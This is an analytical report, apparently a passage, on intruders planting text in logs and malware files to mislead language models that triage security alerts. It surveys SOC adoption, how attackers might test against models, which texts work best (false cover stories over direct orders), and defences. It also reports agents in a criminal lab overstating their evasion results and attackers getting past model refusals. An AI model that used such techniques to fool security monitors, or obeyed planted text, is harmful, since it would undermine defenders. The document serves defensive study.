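The example treats a and d as independent, but they may be linked. A search for known sentences can find planted text whether or not the SOC has a model, while a model that reads the text and isn't misled by it may report it as suspicious. If all the added detection came from such reports, doubling a would also double d, and the net gain would be 450 instead of 5,450. So whether wider adoption encourages intruders depends a lot on whether models report planted text that fails to mislead them.

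Human review that covers every verdict and catches four out of five wrong ones has the same effect as lowering G to 20,000, which turns the starting case into a loss of 4,000. The loss would be larger if reviewers also noticed the planted sentence, since that would raise d.

G and L also differ between intruders. Someone who publishes malicious packages from throwaway accounts might gain 5,000 from a package that gets through and lose 500 if a scanner catches it. With a set back to 0.3 and d at 0.2, the expected gain is about 262 and the expected loss is 150, so trying is still worthwhile. A ransomware crew that has spent weeks getting into a company has far more to lose. Package attackers have tried the technique several times and no ransomware crew is known to have done so, which fits these differences but doesn't prove that anyone reasons this way.

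Most intruders don't know a, r, s or d, so they guess. The people who copied FRUITSHELL's comment word for word probably made no calculation. The rule is more useful for showing which changes would make attempts more or less attractive than for predicting what a particular intruder will do.

### How many SOCs have a model reading the evidence?

Surveys help more with estimating a than with any other quantity in the rule, but none measures it directly. They record whether an organisation uses AI, not the chance that a model reads a particular log entry or file.

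In the SANS SOC survey, which is the closest to the subject, 36% of SOCs had made AI or machine-learning tools part of a defined workflow, and another 43% used them outside one. The remaining 21% either prohibited the tools or did not know.

In Bromiley's survey, also for SANS, 78% of respondents were actively using AI in their security strategy, up from 50% in 2025. For specific tasks, 56% of teams used generative AI, which includes language models, to analyze logs, while 47% used AI in general to investigate incidents and 39% used it for automated response. These figures are probably too high for security teams as a whole, because everybody in the sample either used AI or planned to.

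Other surveys give similar totals for different questions. The World Economic Forum's *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2026* (2026) found that 77% of organisations had adopted AI for cybersecurity, most commonly for phishing detection (52%). *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a survey by the security vendor Darktrace, also found 77%, but for organisations with generative AI somewhere in their security products. Darktrace suspects that some respondents confused one type of AI with another.

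The agreement between these numbers is therefore less impressive than it looks. ISACA's *State of Cybersecurity 2025-2026* (2025), a survey of more than 3,800 security professionals by their professional association, gives a much lower estimate, with only 32% using AI for threat detection and 28% using it to automate routine tasks. Adoption has grown quickly since that September 2025 survey, but part of the gap must come from differences in what the surveys asked. A team that occasionally asks a chatbot to explain an error message uses AI for security, but might not say it uses AI to detect threats.

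Intruders gain little from targeting a model that defenders use only occasionally. One head of security told Thurner and colleagues that the SOC produces millions of logs a day and can't put them all into a language model. A model probably receives mainly the logs that belong to an alert or that an analyst chooses to give it. An intruder who wants a model to read a log entry may therefore have to set off an alert first, which a careful intruder would normally avoid. Emails are different, because a SOC can have a model read every suspicious one. One interviewee's SOC had built a tool for this and used it on more than 300 emails that had got past the spam filters.

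When an unknown SOC has raised an alert and the intruder's text is part of the evidence, a reasonable guess for *a* is about 0.3. SANS's figure of 36% for defined workflows is a little too high here because it includes older kinds of machine learning and workflows unrelated to triage. In the Prophet survey, 40% of respondents had deployed AI in the SOC and another 56% were evaluating or piloting it, but Prophet sells AI for SOCs. The chance is far lower for a log entry that sets off no alert. It is probably higher for a file that scanners and researchers worldwide examine, though many of those readers have no power over the intruder's target.

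### How many let the model decide?

The surveys disagree about autonomy too, mostly because they define it differently.

| Survey | Who the figures cover | How much the AI does without a person |
|---|---|---|
| Bromiley | Organisations using AI for security | 7% call their AI fully autonomous, with very little oversight |
| Prophet Security | SOCs that have deployed AI | 57% review every verdict before closing the alert; 30% let the AI carry out low-risk actions and 13% medium-risk ones; none leave it unsupervised |
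| Darktrace | All respondents | 14% let AI act independently, including some remediation; 70% require a person's approval for actions |

In Darktrace's survey, 18% of chief information security officers said their AI could act independently, but only 9% of threat analysts did. The analysts work with the tools every day, so their figure is probably more accurate.

Prophet's numbers imply that 43% of the SOCs that had deployed AI close at least some alerts without a person reviewing the verdict. Since 40% of the SOCs surveyed had deployed it, that is about 17% of the total. Bromiley's 7% of users is about 5% of all respondents to that survey. So perhaps one SOC in ten lets a model make decisions that matter to an intruder without a person checking them first. The plausible range is from one in twenty to one in six.

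If only these SOCs offered the full gain of 100,000 and the others offered nothing, a would be 0.1 in the illustrative example, and the expected gain would be 1,750, well below the cost of 5,050. Under those assumptions, an intruder would lose by adding the text without knowing how victims used AI, but would gain if they could identify the tenth of SOCs that offered the full gain.

The share is likely to grow. A vendor-contributed article in The Hacker News (2026) cites a survey of roughly 200 SOCs in which the use of AI agents rose by 118% in a year, but it doesn't give the starting level. In Bromiley's survey, 37% of respondents were confident in AI decisions on alert triage without human involvement, though only 7% described their AI as fully autonomous. Only 30% were as confident in AI decisions on whether a threat was real.

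Bad experiences may slow the change. In the same survey, 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detects or responds to threats, up from 45% a year earlier, and about two-thirds said an AI tool had misled them at least once in the past 12 months. Without being asked, many of the practitioners who spoke to Thurner and colleagues also raised concerns about attacks on the models themselves, such as prompt injection. Even so, many were strongly willing to adopt language models because they felt competition left them little choice.

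## Can intruders find out what a defender uses and test against it?

Intruders can often learn which security products a defender uses, and some criminal groups already test their malware on copies of those products. They have a much harder time learning which language model reads the evidence, what instructions it has and what it is allowed to do. They can try planted text on public models, but text that works on one model or in one harness often fails in another. There is no public evidence so far of an intruder testing against a defensive model before an attack.

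Under the rule for when an attempt is worthwhile, knowing whether a model reads the evidence could add a lot to an intruder's expected gain. In the illustrative starting case, which uses invented numbers, the intruder guesses that there is a 30% chance that a model reads the evidence, and the expected gain is 5,250. Confirming that a model does read it raises the expected gain to 17,500. Doubling the text's success rate through testing, while still guessing whether there is a model, raises it only to 10,500.

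### What shows from outside

The EDR product is usually the easiest part of a vendor stack to identify. It has to run on every computer it protects, so an intruder who has broken into one of them can normally find its name among the running programs. Intruders can learn about other parts before they break in, because employers advertise for analysts with experience of a particular SIEM and vendors often publish customer lists.

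The intruder can then learn what those products do from public documentation. For example, a listing on AWS, Amazon's cloud service, describes SentinelOne's Purple AI as a generative AI analyst that automates threat hunting and summarizes complex incidents. An intruder who finds SentinelOne's software on a computer can look this up and conclude that a language model may read about the intrusion. However, the customer may not have bought the feature or may not use it.

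Vendors also publish material about where a model fits into their systems. Sophos' *AI Security 2026* (2026) describes two weeks of telemetry in which rules, older machine-learning models and filters reduced 11.8 trillion events to 81,573 high and critical alerts, or about one for every 145 million events. Sophos thinks reasoning models should work only on what remains after this filtering. An intruder who reads the report can therefore work out that a sentence in an ordinary log entry would almost never reach a language model in such a system.

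| What an intruder would like to know | Where it may show | What usually stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The EDR product | Programs on a compromised computer | Its settings |
| The SIEM | Job advertisements, customer lists | Whether the SOC still uses it |
| Whether a product includes a language model | Product documentation | Whether this customer has turned it on |
| Which model it is | Sometimes the documentation | The version, and any changes the vendor has made |
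| Instructions, harness and response permissions | Rarely anywhere public | Nearly everything |

The model often runs on the vendor's servers, so an intruder won't find it by searching the compromised computer. The bottom row of the table also affects an intruder's gain the most, because it includes whether the model can close an alert without a person.

An intruder with a login to the SOC's own tools could see much more. Uren (2025) explains in *Security Vendors Are Constantly Being Attacked* that stolen passwords sometimes work on a company's security products. But an intruder with that access can change the settings to make the products less likely to detect the attack, and so has little need to mislead a model.

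### The market in EDR access

Criminals have tested malware against security products for years. In *Top Tier Target* (2025), the security company SentinelOne, whose research group analyzed Gaslight, reported that criminals buy, sell and rent access to EDR software and its control consoles, on well-known forums and increasingly in private chats. Some sellers offer "EDR Testing-as-a-Service", which lets a customer try malware against several products without owning any of them.

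Ransomware groups use access to security products to prepare their attacks. Leaked messages from one group, Black Basta, show its operators testing against products from SentinelOne, CrowdStrike, Carbon Black and Palo Alto Networks before launching attacks. Another group, Nitrogen, buys genuine licences instead of using the criminal market. It impersonates real companies, with lookalike web addresses and email accounts, and buys from small resellers that do little to check their customers. Other groups have offered employees of target companies $20,000 or more for inside help.

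Vendors try to stop this. SentinelOne looks for unusual use of its consoles and revokes access, which cuts a leaked copy of the software off from the rest of the platform. Sellers of test services, in turn, worry that the product will send a customer's new malware to the vendor for analysis. Uren notes that they put the test machines behind a firewall to prevent this.

The firewall probably makes these services much less useful for testing planted text, because a language model on the vendor's servers can't analyze a file it never receives. EDR software can still detect a good deal on the computer itself. If the tester opens the connection, the vendor may receive the malware. Public scanning services have the same drawback, because an uploaded file can end up with researchers, as Skynet did.

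### The lab that Sophos found

In May 2026, Sophos discovered a test lab that a criminal group had built. *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection*, which Sophos published in June, describes several virtual machines (simulated computers). One ran Sophos's EDR software, one ran CrowdStrike's, and a third had no EDR, for comparison. The group also tested against Windows Defender. Defender had its own machine according to the foreword of *AI Security 2026*, but the more detailed accounts don't list one.

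About a dozen AI agents did much of the work. They read articles by security researchers, picked out techniques, tried them in the lab and wrote up the results, which people then reviewed. The group developed nearly 80 modules and tested over 70 techniques. Sophos estimates that the agents cut weeks of trial and error to days. It has also linked the operator to later ransomware attacks and data theft.

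The agents reported that most modules failed at first, but that nearly all of them got past the EDR software after several rounds. The recorded test output didn't fully support this. In Help Net Security's *Sophos uncovers AI-powered malware lab built for EDR evasion*, Rafe Pilling of Sophos says that hallucinations, false statements that a model presents as fact, probably explain part of the difference. An intruder who had agents test planted text would have the same problem, and might carry out a real attack with text that had never worked in testing.

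Sophos found the lab because one of the lab's computers was registered in a customer's tenant, the customer's account on Sophos's platform. Malicious files in a test folder on this unfamiliar machine set off alerts. The group may have obtained the customer's installer, in which case the software it was trying to defeat was sending alerts to Sophos throughout.

The lab tested EDR software, not language models. It is good evidence that at least one ransomware operator has the patience for systematic offline testing, but whether such groups will put the same effort into planted text depends on how easy it is to test and how much they would learn.

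### Why language models may be easier to test on

An intruder can test planted text by giving it to a model and reading the answer, without renting a security product or running any malware. Vendors that don't train their own models have only a few leading providers to choose from, so a small number of public models probably power many security products, and anyone can open an account with the same providers.

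Sophos's researchers have developed a technique to counter this sameness, which they call "LLM salting". It slightly changes how each deployment of a model behaves, so that an attack prepared on one copy can't simply be reused on all the others.

Some models have open weights, so anyone can download them and run them privately. An intruder who learns that a defender uses one of these models can test attacks on an exact copy without any provider seeing the tests. This is a drawback of switching to an open model to get around refusals, as Hugging Face did.

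AI can also write the text and run the trials. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026) introduces a model trained to find weaknesses in the company's other models, and reports that OpenAI's earlier models are highly vulnerable to it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI is now using AI to attack its own AI*, GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of test scenarios, compared with 13% for human testers. OpenAI has not released GPT-Red, so intruders can't use it.

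They may be able to build something similar, though. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to write injected text, using only ordinary customer access to OpenAI's models. Within ten tries, this model got GPT-5.6-Terra to carry out the attacker's task in 45% of test cases. The tests involved agents that shop, manage code and handle everyday chores. Making such an agent do something extra isn't the same as making a security model call a malicious file harmless, but the result shows that a determined outsider can automate the search for text that works.

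### Transfer between models

An intruder who doesn't know which model the defender uses has to test text on a different one and hope it also works on the defender's. Researchers call it transfer when the same text works on both models, and several have measured it on general-purpose agents.

In *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026) tuned attack text on a small open model, Qwen3-4B, and tried the successful attacks on seven others. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts on 13 models. They then tried a sample of the successful attacks on every model. Yin and colleagues tried their trained attacker on six models it had not been trained against.

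| Study | Developed against | Tried on | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | Larger models of the same family | 22–36% |
| Hofer and colleagues | Qwen3-4B | GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Under 2% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5, the hardest to beat | The other models | 44–81% |
| Dziemian and colleagues | Qwen3 VL 235B, a weaker open model | Claude Opus 4.5 | 0% |
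| Yin and colleagues | GPT-5.6-Terra | Six unseen models | 22–95% within ten tries |

Text that beats a strong model usually works on weaker ones too, but the reverse is rarely true. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025), attacks that worked on GPT-5 also worked on other models 82.5% of the time on average. *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025) covers text planted in scientific papers to raise the scores AI reviewers give, where the person planting it doesn't know which model will read it. Text tuned on GPT-5 raised DeepSeek's and Gemini's scores by more than two points, but text tuned on DeepSeek raised GPT-5's by only 0.15.

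A cautious intruder has to choose between private tests and realistic ones. Tests on open models are private, but in these studies those models were mostly easier to mislead than the leading hosted ones, so success on them is weak evidence that an attack would work against a SOC that uses a leading model. The strongest hosted models are much better to practise on, but tests on them leave records with a company that may be looking for abuse. If open models become as hard to mislead as the best hosted ones, intruders will be able to run realistic tests in private.

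Transfer was just as uneven in a test on malware analysis. In *ALIBI*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) planted text in 35 malicious programs that Gemini 2.5 Pro had correctly identified. Gemini then classified 30 of them as benign, while GPT-5.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7, both newer, classified none that way. The text may still have had some effect on the newer models. GPT-5.5 Pro rated 25 of the 35 as less than malicious, although it had rated at least nine of those as only suspicious before the text was added. An intruder who had tested the text on Gemini would have expected a benign verdict about 86% of the time, but would have got none against a SOC using either of the other models.

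### Trying again and again

An intruder who has a model to practise on can keep trying until an attack works. In tests by Hofer and colleagues, an automated search succeeded against GPT-5 in about 5% of individual tries, but it found at least one working attack in 30% of cases over four separate runs.

In the competition, successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants did not run out of ideas after the obvious ones. But some tasks are evidently far harder to attack than others, and an intruder can't choose the task that a SOC gives its model. Participants made about 12,000 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5, and 0.5% succeeded. If they had spread these attempts evenly over the 37 scenarios, and each attempt had had the same chance of success, they would have beaten the model in about 80% of scenarios. They beat it in 13, or 35%.

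An attack that worked in testing may also fail when an intruder uses it for real. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed, though at least half of those against the Claude and GPT models worked again. Unlike a real intruder, the participants who wrote the attacks could read the conversation before writing their text and see how the agent responded. An intruder who sends a file to a real SOC may get one try and never see the model's answer.

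### What a test leaves out

An intruder who guesses the right model still has to test it without the defender's instructions and harness, and those can change the result a lot. Pandey and Bhujang gave GPT-4o mini, by now a very old model, logs containing one kind of planted text. With a bare prompt, the model labelled 68% of the attacks benign. When the researchers marked each field of the log as untrusted data, the share fell to 15%. When they also made the model choose from a few fixed answers, it rose to 33%. So an intruder who learned that a SOC had added protections still couldn't tell how much they would help.

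Choi and colleagues found a similar effect with Gemini 2.5 Pro. When they told the model to treat a file's claims about itself as unverified, the number of malicious programs it called benign fell from 29 to 15 out of 35. Hidden instructions make an intruder's test results less reliable, but in both studies some planted text still worked after the change.

An attack's success also depends on the type of task. Hofer and colleagues tuned attack text to work across many office, banking and chat tasks, but against GPT-5 it failed completely on travel tasks, which they had left out of the tuning. Yin and colleagues trained an attacker on one set of tasks, and on a different set it still beat GPT-5.6-Terra in 30% of cases within ten tries.

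Models also change after the intruder has tested them. According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed one of its prompt-injection benchmarks one-sixth as often as GPT-5.5, its leading model four months earlier. The benchmark covers direct injections, so the improvement may differ for text hidden in evidence. Some updates help less. When Yin and colleagues moved from one version of Meta's Muse Spark to the next, an attacker trained on the older version still succeeded 74% of the time, down from 82%.

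But that attacker writes new text for each case, and fixed text did much worse. A standard text that Yin and colleagues used for comparison scored 0% on five of their six unseen models. Once an intruder has sent out a malicious file, they can't rewrite the text inside it, even if the defender replaces the model that reads it. So the text in a file loses its value faster than the ability to write such text does.

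A defender can also use several models. If a SOC had used all three models in the malware test and cleared a file only when all three classified it as benign, none of the 35 programs would have got through. This costs more, and one model that flags too many files could hold up a lot of harmless ones. The protection is also weaker than this result suggests, because models share weaknesses, and the attacks that beat Claude Opus 4.5 worked on other models about half the time or more. But the intruder would need text that misleads every model in the group, without knowing which models the defender uses.

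### What attackers do with hosted models

Providers can look for customers who use their models to prepare attacks, and the models sometimes refuse to help. When Hofer and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to write their attacks, about 47% of the results were at first refusals or empty, and it took some work to reduce this to 23%. The model also occasionally produced text that warned its target about the attack.

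But these obstacles are not very high. Yin and colleagues made 5,600 attack attempts on each model, evidently through ordinary customer accounts. A provider would also struggle to distinguish an intruder who asks a model whether a script is malicious from an analyst who asks the same thing as part of their job.

The best evidence on what criminals ask models to do comes from a study that Cisco Talos published in August 2026. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor log prompts on the user's computer, and Talos collected many of these logs from attackers who had failed to remove them. Safety rules had stopped few of these attackers. Most simply told the model that they had permission, for example by claiming to own the equipment. One whose requests kept being refused switched to an uncensored model, which did the work.

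Talos doesn't describe anyone preparing an attack on a defensive model. The attackers used AI to write malicious software, to run fraud and bulk email on a larger scale, and to search for vulnerabilities. One man had an assistant build attack tools for a network of nearly 2,000 Android TVs, and another group of logs came from an operation that stole passwords and keys from web servers. In the closest case, a security tester's assistant ran into a web firewall, which is a security product but not a language model, and disguised its requests as ordinary traffic to get past it.

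This is useful evidence that such preparation isn't yet routine, though weaker than it first appears. Talos chose its cases to illustrate a range of uses, and doesn't say how many logs it read or whether it searched them for text aimed at defenders' models. Careful attackers are less likely to leave logs. Many attackers in the study targeted TVs, badly secured download programs and small web applications, whose owners seldom have a SOC, so they had little reason to prepare for a defensive model.

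The word-for-word copies of FRUITSHELL's comment suggest that few authors test their planted text. Skynet's author apparently didn't either, since a few minutes of testing would have shown that OpenAI's models ignored the text. Gaslight is the most likely exception, because writing its 38 fake messages would have been a lot of work for someone who had never seen a model react to any of them.

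## Would the planted text reach the model and change its output?

Planted text usually reaches the model if it is in a file the model analyzes, but usually doesn't if it is in a log entry, because a SOC gives its model only a small fraction of its logs. Whether text that reaches the model changes its output depends mostly on what the text says, which model it is and the model's task. Success rates in laboratory tests range from zero to 100%. Direct instructions to the model now mostly fail, while believable false explanations work more often and are harder to detect.

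### From an event to the model

An intruder can put a sentence meant for the model in a request to a company's website, but the sentence can be lost at several stages before the model reads it. The server may not record the part of the request that contains it. If it does, a collector passes the record to the SIEM, which splits it into named fields and may drop or shorten some of them. Detection rules compare the record with known signs of an attack. If nothing matches, the record stays in storage and probably no model ever reads it. If the rules raise an alert, the harness chooses which records to show the model, often with a limit on how many. Some systems have another model summarize the records first, and the summary may leave the sentence out.

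In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) measured how much data reaches a language model in a simulated company of 200 people, with systems modelled on public descriptions of Google's infrastructure. About 422,500 events a day produced 4,732 suspicious signals, which the software merged into 85 alerts for the model. The model received at most 25 events per alert, so no more than about 2,100 events a day, or 0.5% of the total, reached it.

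An intruder's events are much more likely than the average event to be in that 0.5%, since detection rules are designed to catch them. But even when the model reads them, its answer may not matter, because in the complete system that Canale recommends, the most serious alerts go straight to analysts and the model judges only the rest.

| What happened in the simulation | Attacks |
|---|---|
| The system raised no alert | 82 |
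| Analysts saw an alert whatever the model said | 102 |
| The outcome depended on the model | 25 |

Planted text could therefore have changed the outcome of at most 25 of the 209 attacks, or 12%. The intruder didn't need it in attacks that raised no alert, and if analysts saw the alert anyway, the text would have helped only if it misled them too.

Canale designed this system to limit the model's power, and a SOC that sends every alert to its model gives planted text far more chances. But other defenders also have reasons to narrow the model's job. Elastic, which sells a SIEM, advises customers to close clear-cut false alarms with an ordinary database query, because a query costs less than a model and persuasive text can't change its result. A SOC that combined Canale's design with Elastic's advice would leave its model only the ambiguous alerts, where a sentence from the intruder probably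 makes the most difference.

Text planted in a file goes through far fewer steps to reach the model, and a comment near the top will normally arrive intact. It may not arrive if the file is too long for the model or if the harness removes comments first.

### Guessing what survives

An outsider who knows which SIEM a company uses still doesn't know how the company has set it up. Two customers of the same vendor can keep different parts of the same request, because each decides what its servers record, how long a value can be and which values go to the model. The outsider also gets no reply showing whether the planted text reached the model.

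Seymour's DEF CON study addresses this question most directly. Seymour, who works at Salesforce, catalogued the attacker-controlled fields that survive in a SIEM in everyday use. He then tested whether text in each field reached the agents that rely on the SIEM and changed what they did. The published abstract describes this design but gives no figures, so it doesn't show how many fields survive.

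One test suggests that a failed login can carry two or three sentences of planted text into the Windows event log. A researcher at LevelBlue, a security services company, sent 240 characters of filler and found all of them in the log, despite expecting Windows to cut off long values. A SIEM could still shorten the text later.

An intruder who doesn't know where to plant text can also put it in many places at once. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues tested this in *When AIOps Become “AI Oops”* on agents that diagnose and repair faults in a company's IT systems. These aren't SOC agents, but they read similar logs. The simulated attacker had no inside access and didn't know what the target recorded. An automated tool found the pages and functions that outsiders could reach, then sent faulty requests with the planted text in every part it could safely change. It used faulty requests because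 systems tend to record failures in detail.

On a test copy of a social network, the tool sent 120 requests and left 29 records that contained the text. If each record came from a different request, a request chosen at random had about a 24% chance of leaving the text in the logs, and ten such requests would have had about a 94% chance of leaving it at least once. An intruder's uncertainty about fields is therefore a serious obstacle if they make one careful attempt, but a weak one if they can make many.

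The drawback for the intruder is that a burst of faulty requests looks like an attack. In this experiment, more than 100 errors within a minute raised an alert. The simulated attacker wanted the alert because it made the agent start reading. This approach suits an intruder who hopes to make an agent do something harmful much better than it suits a data thief, who would be drawing attention to an intrusion that the SOC might have missed.

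Sometimes the intruder doesn't have to guess. SC Media's *‘GhostJacking’ attack turns error logs into indirect prompt injections* reports that Tenet, the company behind the firewall demonstration at DEF CON, found over 2,700 exposed keys for Datadog and nearly 2,400 for Sentry, two services that collect error reports from software. Anyone with one of these keys can submit a false report and control every field in it.

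The same research shows that a summary doesn't necessarily remove planted text. Sentry's own agent, Seer, read a false error report and repeated the attacker's suggested fix as its own finding. The coding agent Cursor then acted on that finding and ran the attacker's software. The planted text had become more credible because it now seemed to come from Seer rather than from a log.

### Which records the harness selects

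Even if a record survives intact, the harness must still select it for the model. Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* measured this step separately. The researchers built a tool that searched stored logs for the records most relevant to an analyst's question and gave them to a model to summarize. The attacker tried to get a false contact address into the summary.

When the researchers put one planted record among 100 logs, the search never selected it and the attack never worked. This doesn't show that the model resisted the attack, because the model never saw the text. When they put one planted record among 50 logs, the search selected it every time, but the models still never repeated the address.

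The researchers also tried wording the planted record to resemble what an analyst would ask about. The search always selected that version when it had 100 logs to choose from and never when it had 50. This pattern has no obvious explanation, and an outsider could not have predicted it.

Defenders can also keep planted text from reaching the model. Pasquini and colleagues built a filter that finds the parts of a record that outsiders can write and replaces them with neutral labels, so that a strange username, for instance, becomes "User#12". When they repeated their attacks with the filter in place, none succeeded.

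This works well for repairing faults, where the visitor's exact words rarely matter. It suits a SOC less well, because in some attacks those words are the main evidence. The SOC could have ordinary software inspect the words and pass the model only a label such as "contains database commands", but the labels would cover only what the software was built to detect.

### How often the text works

Most published tests deliver the text to the model and count how often the result suits the attacker. *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs* (Karanjai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used 12,847 log entries, 2,569 of which contained planted text. *The Dark Side of Autonomy* (Nakajima, 2026) tested an agent that examines computers after a break-in. The intruder already controlled one of those computers and wanted the agent to report that it had found nothing.

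| Study | Task | Models | How often the text worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karanjai and colleagues | Analyzing network logs | Three models in commercial use | 83.4% on average, 88.2% at most |
| Pandey and Bhujang | Classifying attacks, summarizing them or recommending a response | GPT-4o mini | 0–96%; average 26.6% with a bare prompt |
| Emerging Evaluations Project | Summarizing logs | Five small open models | 16.1% (362 of 2,250 runs) |
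| Nakajima | Searching a computer for signs of an intruder | gpt-oss-120B, Qwen3-235B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Flash-Lite | 0–100%, depending on model and prompt |
| Canale | Triage of alerts | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 4 | 22% and 17% on the first try |
| Pasquini and colleagues | Repairing IT faults | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 | 90% (180 trials) |
| *LogJack* | Debugging cloud systems | Eight models | 0–86.2% |

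For malware, the figure is the 35% or so that Fetterman reports for the best techniques, which means that the others did worse.

These percentages measure different things. In *LogJack*, planted text succeeded only if the agent ran the attacker's exact command. Pandey and Bhujang counted a success when a summary merely played down an attack. Canale's figures exclude attacks that the model dismissed even without planted text. An average of the whole table would be meaningless, but the differences within each study show what makes planted text more or less effective.

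### Orders and cover stories

A direct order to ignore the instructions and report the log as harmless was once the standard example of prompt injection, but it now rarely works. In Pandey and Bhujang's classification tests, such orders never made GPT-4o mini label an attack benign, even with a bare prompt. By contrast, a simple program they wrote to imitate a model's behavior, based on earlier research, predicted that these orders would succeed 92% of the time.

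Pasquini and colleagues got a similar result with ten standard injections from public sources. None worked, even on the setup that had been easiest to attack and with the extra safeguards switched off. Canale's fixed orders caused Flash-Lite to close one attack and Gemini 4 to close none.

The texts that worked were mostly cover stories, which describe the suspicious activity as routine or approved work without giving the model instructions. Canale had a small model write such stories for the parts of the evidence an intruder controls and try again after seeing each verdict. Flash-Lite closed 22% of the remaining attacks on the first try and 56% within eight tries. Gemini 4 closed 17% on the first try, and three more tries added nothing. That 17% was only about four attacks, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

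Pasquini and colleagues' successful texts similarly gave a plausible but false cause for the errors and suggested a repair that would have made the system less secure.

Many harnesses include a rule that the model must treat everything in the logs as data and never as instructions. This helps against planted instructions, but a cover story is data, so a model can follow the rule and still accept a false explanation. The defense is to check the story against a source the intruder can't write to, such as the company's record of approved changes. A human analyst who skipped that check might accept the story too.

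### The task and the prompt

Summaries are easier to manipulate than classifications. Pandey and Bhujang planted text that imitated the formatting of the model's input, so that the log seemed to have ended with a harmless conclusion. With a bare prompt, this text worked in 17% of classifications and 96% of summaries. With their strictest set of defenses, it still worked in 38% of summaries. A model writing a summary can leave out the attack without deciding whether the log shows one, as it must when choosing a label.

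The defenses lowered the attacks' average success rate from 26.6% to 11.8% across all tasks and types of text. Most of the improvement came from marking the log's fields as untrusted.

The defender's wording can matter as much as the intruder's. Nakajima gave four models the same planted text with four versions of the analyst's request, 50 times each. With the most formal version, which asked for the answer in a fixed structure, the text never worked on three of the models and worked 12% of the time on the fourth. With the most casual version, which asked for a quick look and a one-sentence impression, it worked 74% to 98% of the time on three models but never on Gemini 2.5 Flash. On Qwen3-235B, the text's success rate went from 0% with the formal request to 100% with two of the others.

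Nakajima concludes that a fixed answer format protects the agent, but Pandey and Bhujang found that fixed answers made false claims of authority more effective. The results may differ because Pandey and Bhujang applied the restriction after the model had read the text and formed its answer, while Nakajima's request set out the format beforehand. Another possible explanation is that Nakajima's formal request also listed kinds of suspicious activity to look for, which the casual one did not, so some of the protection may have come from the list rather than the format.

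Whether planted text works also depends on how much else the model is reading. In the Emerging Evaluations Project's tests, one planted record among ten logs succeeded 60.4% of the time. Among 50 logs it never succeeded, although it always reached the model. Repeating the record several times among ten logs reduced success to 13.6%, perhaps because the models then treated it as clutter. A SOC shouldn't rely on large batches for protection, because an alert in triage often comes with only a handful of events.

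### Are newer models harder to mislead?

Newer models are generally harder to mislead, but the improvement is uneven. Pasquini and colleagues succeeded in 96% of trials with GPT-4o and 84% with the later GPT-4.1. In the malware test by Choi and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro called most of the programs benign after reading the planted text, but two newer models given the same text never did. The Emerging Evaluations Project tested only small, old models, and the average success rate against them ranged from 2.4% for Phi-3 Mini to 26.4% for Qwen 2.5 7B. The project's researchers warn that a model may resist only because it is bad at following any instruction, which would also make it a bad analyst.

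*LogJack* (Shah, April 2026) made the widest comparison, testing eight models on 32 planted texts, five times each. Llama 3.3 70B ran the attacker's exact command in 86.2% of runs, GPT-4o in 52.5%, Claude Opus 4.6 in 8.8% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. When told not to carry out any fixes, seven of the models ran the command in less than 2% of runs, but Llama still ran it in 30%, so a written instruction can't replace taking away the tool that runs commands.

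According to SC Media, the coding agent that obeyed Tenet's planted text in nine of ten attempts was Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, which never ran the planted command in *LogJack*. Shah wrote one set of texts for all eight models, while Tenet developed an attack against a particular kind of setup, and the harness and tools also differed. Sonnet 4.6's score of 0% was accurate for the texts Shah tried, but it wasn't a reliable guide to what a determined attacker could do.

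Gemini 4 is the only current model named in these tests. Its results suggest that plain orders are close to useless against the best models and that cover stories still sometimes work.

### Mistakes that need no planted text

Models also miss attacks when nobody is trying to mislead them. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, replayed a four-day attack through a working SIEM and had several kinds of agent triage the 1,247 alerts. Every existing approach they studied missed at least 40.4% of the alerts that belonged to the attack. In Canale's study, a model that judged every alert closed all the alerts for between 12 and 17 of the 39 attacks that the detection software had found.

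An intruder should therefore care about how many mistakes planted text adds to those the model already makes. In Canale's test, Gemini 4 wrongly closed 4 of 28 attacks without planted text, and the first cover story added about four more, so about half of the closures would have happened anyway. Flash-Lite wrongly closed 19 of 46 attacks without planted text, and the first cover story added about six.

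Pandey and Bhujang's study does not have this problem. When they gave GPT-4o mini plain orders, it labelled none of the attacks benign. It was evidently recognizing all of them, so the planted text caused the wrong labels in their other tests.

If SOCs adopt more accurate triage systems, intruders will benefit less from ordinary mistakes and have more reason to try to cause new ones. Tsegai and colleagues built a system in which one part of the software challenges each proposed verdict and another judges the dispute against the evidence. It reduced missed attack alerts from 40.4% to 3.1%, and it passed 18.4% of alerts to analysts. But such a system may also be better at detecting a false story, because it checks each verdict against the evidence.

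### Laboratory rates and real intrusions

Most of these figures are probably higher than an intruder would achieve against a well-run SOC. The tests usually guarantee that the text reaches the model, and many use old or small models, or bare prompts. Canale's simulated attacker also learned the verdict after every try, which a real intruder usually wouldn't.

An intrusion also tends to set off more than one alert. Canale repeated the cover-story attack on the complete system, with four rounds of feedback for each of seven attacks. Gemini 4 closed the targeted alert twice, but both times the intrusion had set off another alert that the attacker couldn't influence, so analysts would still have found it. The test covered only seven attacks, and the simulated company had unusually complete logs. A company that records less would have fewer of these additional alerts.

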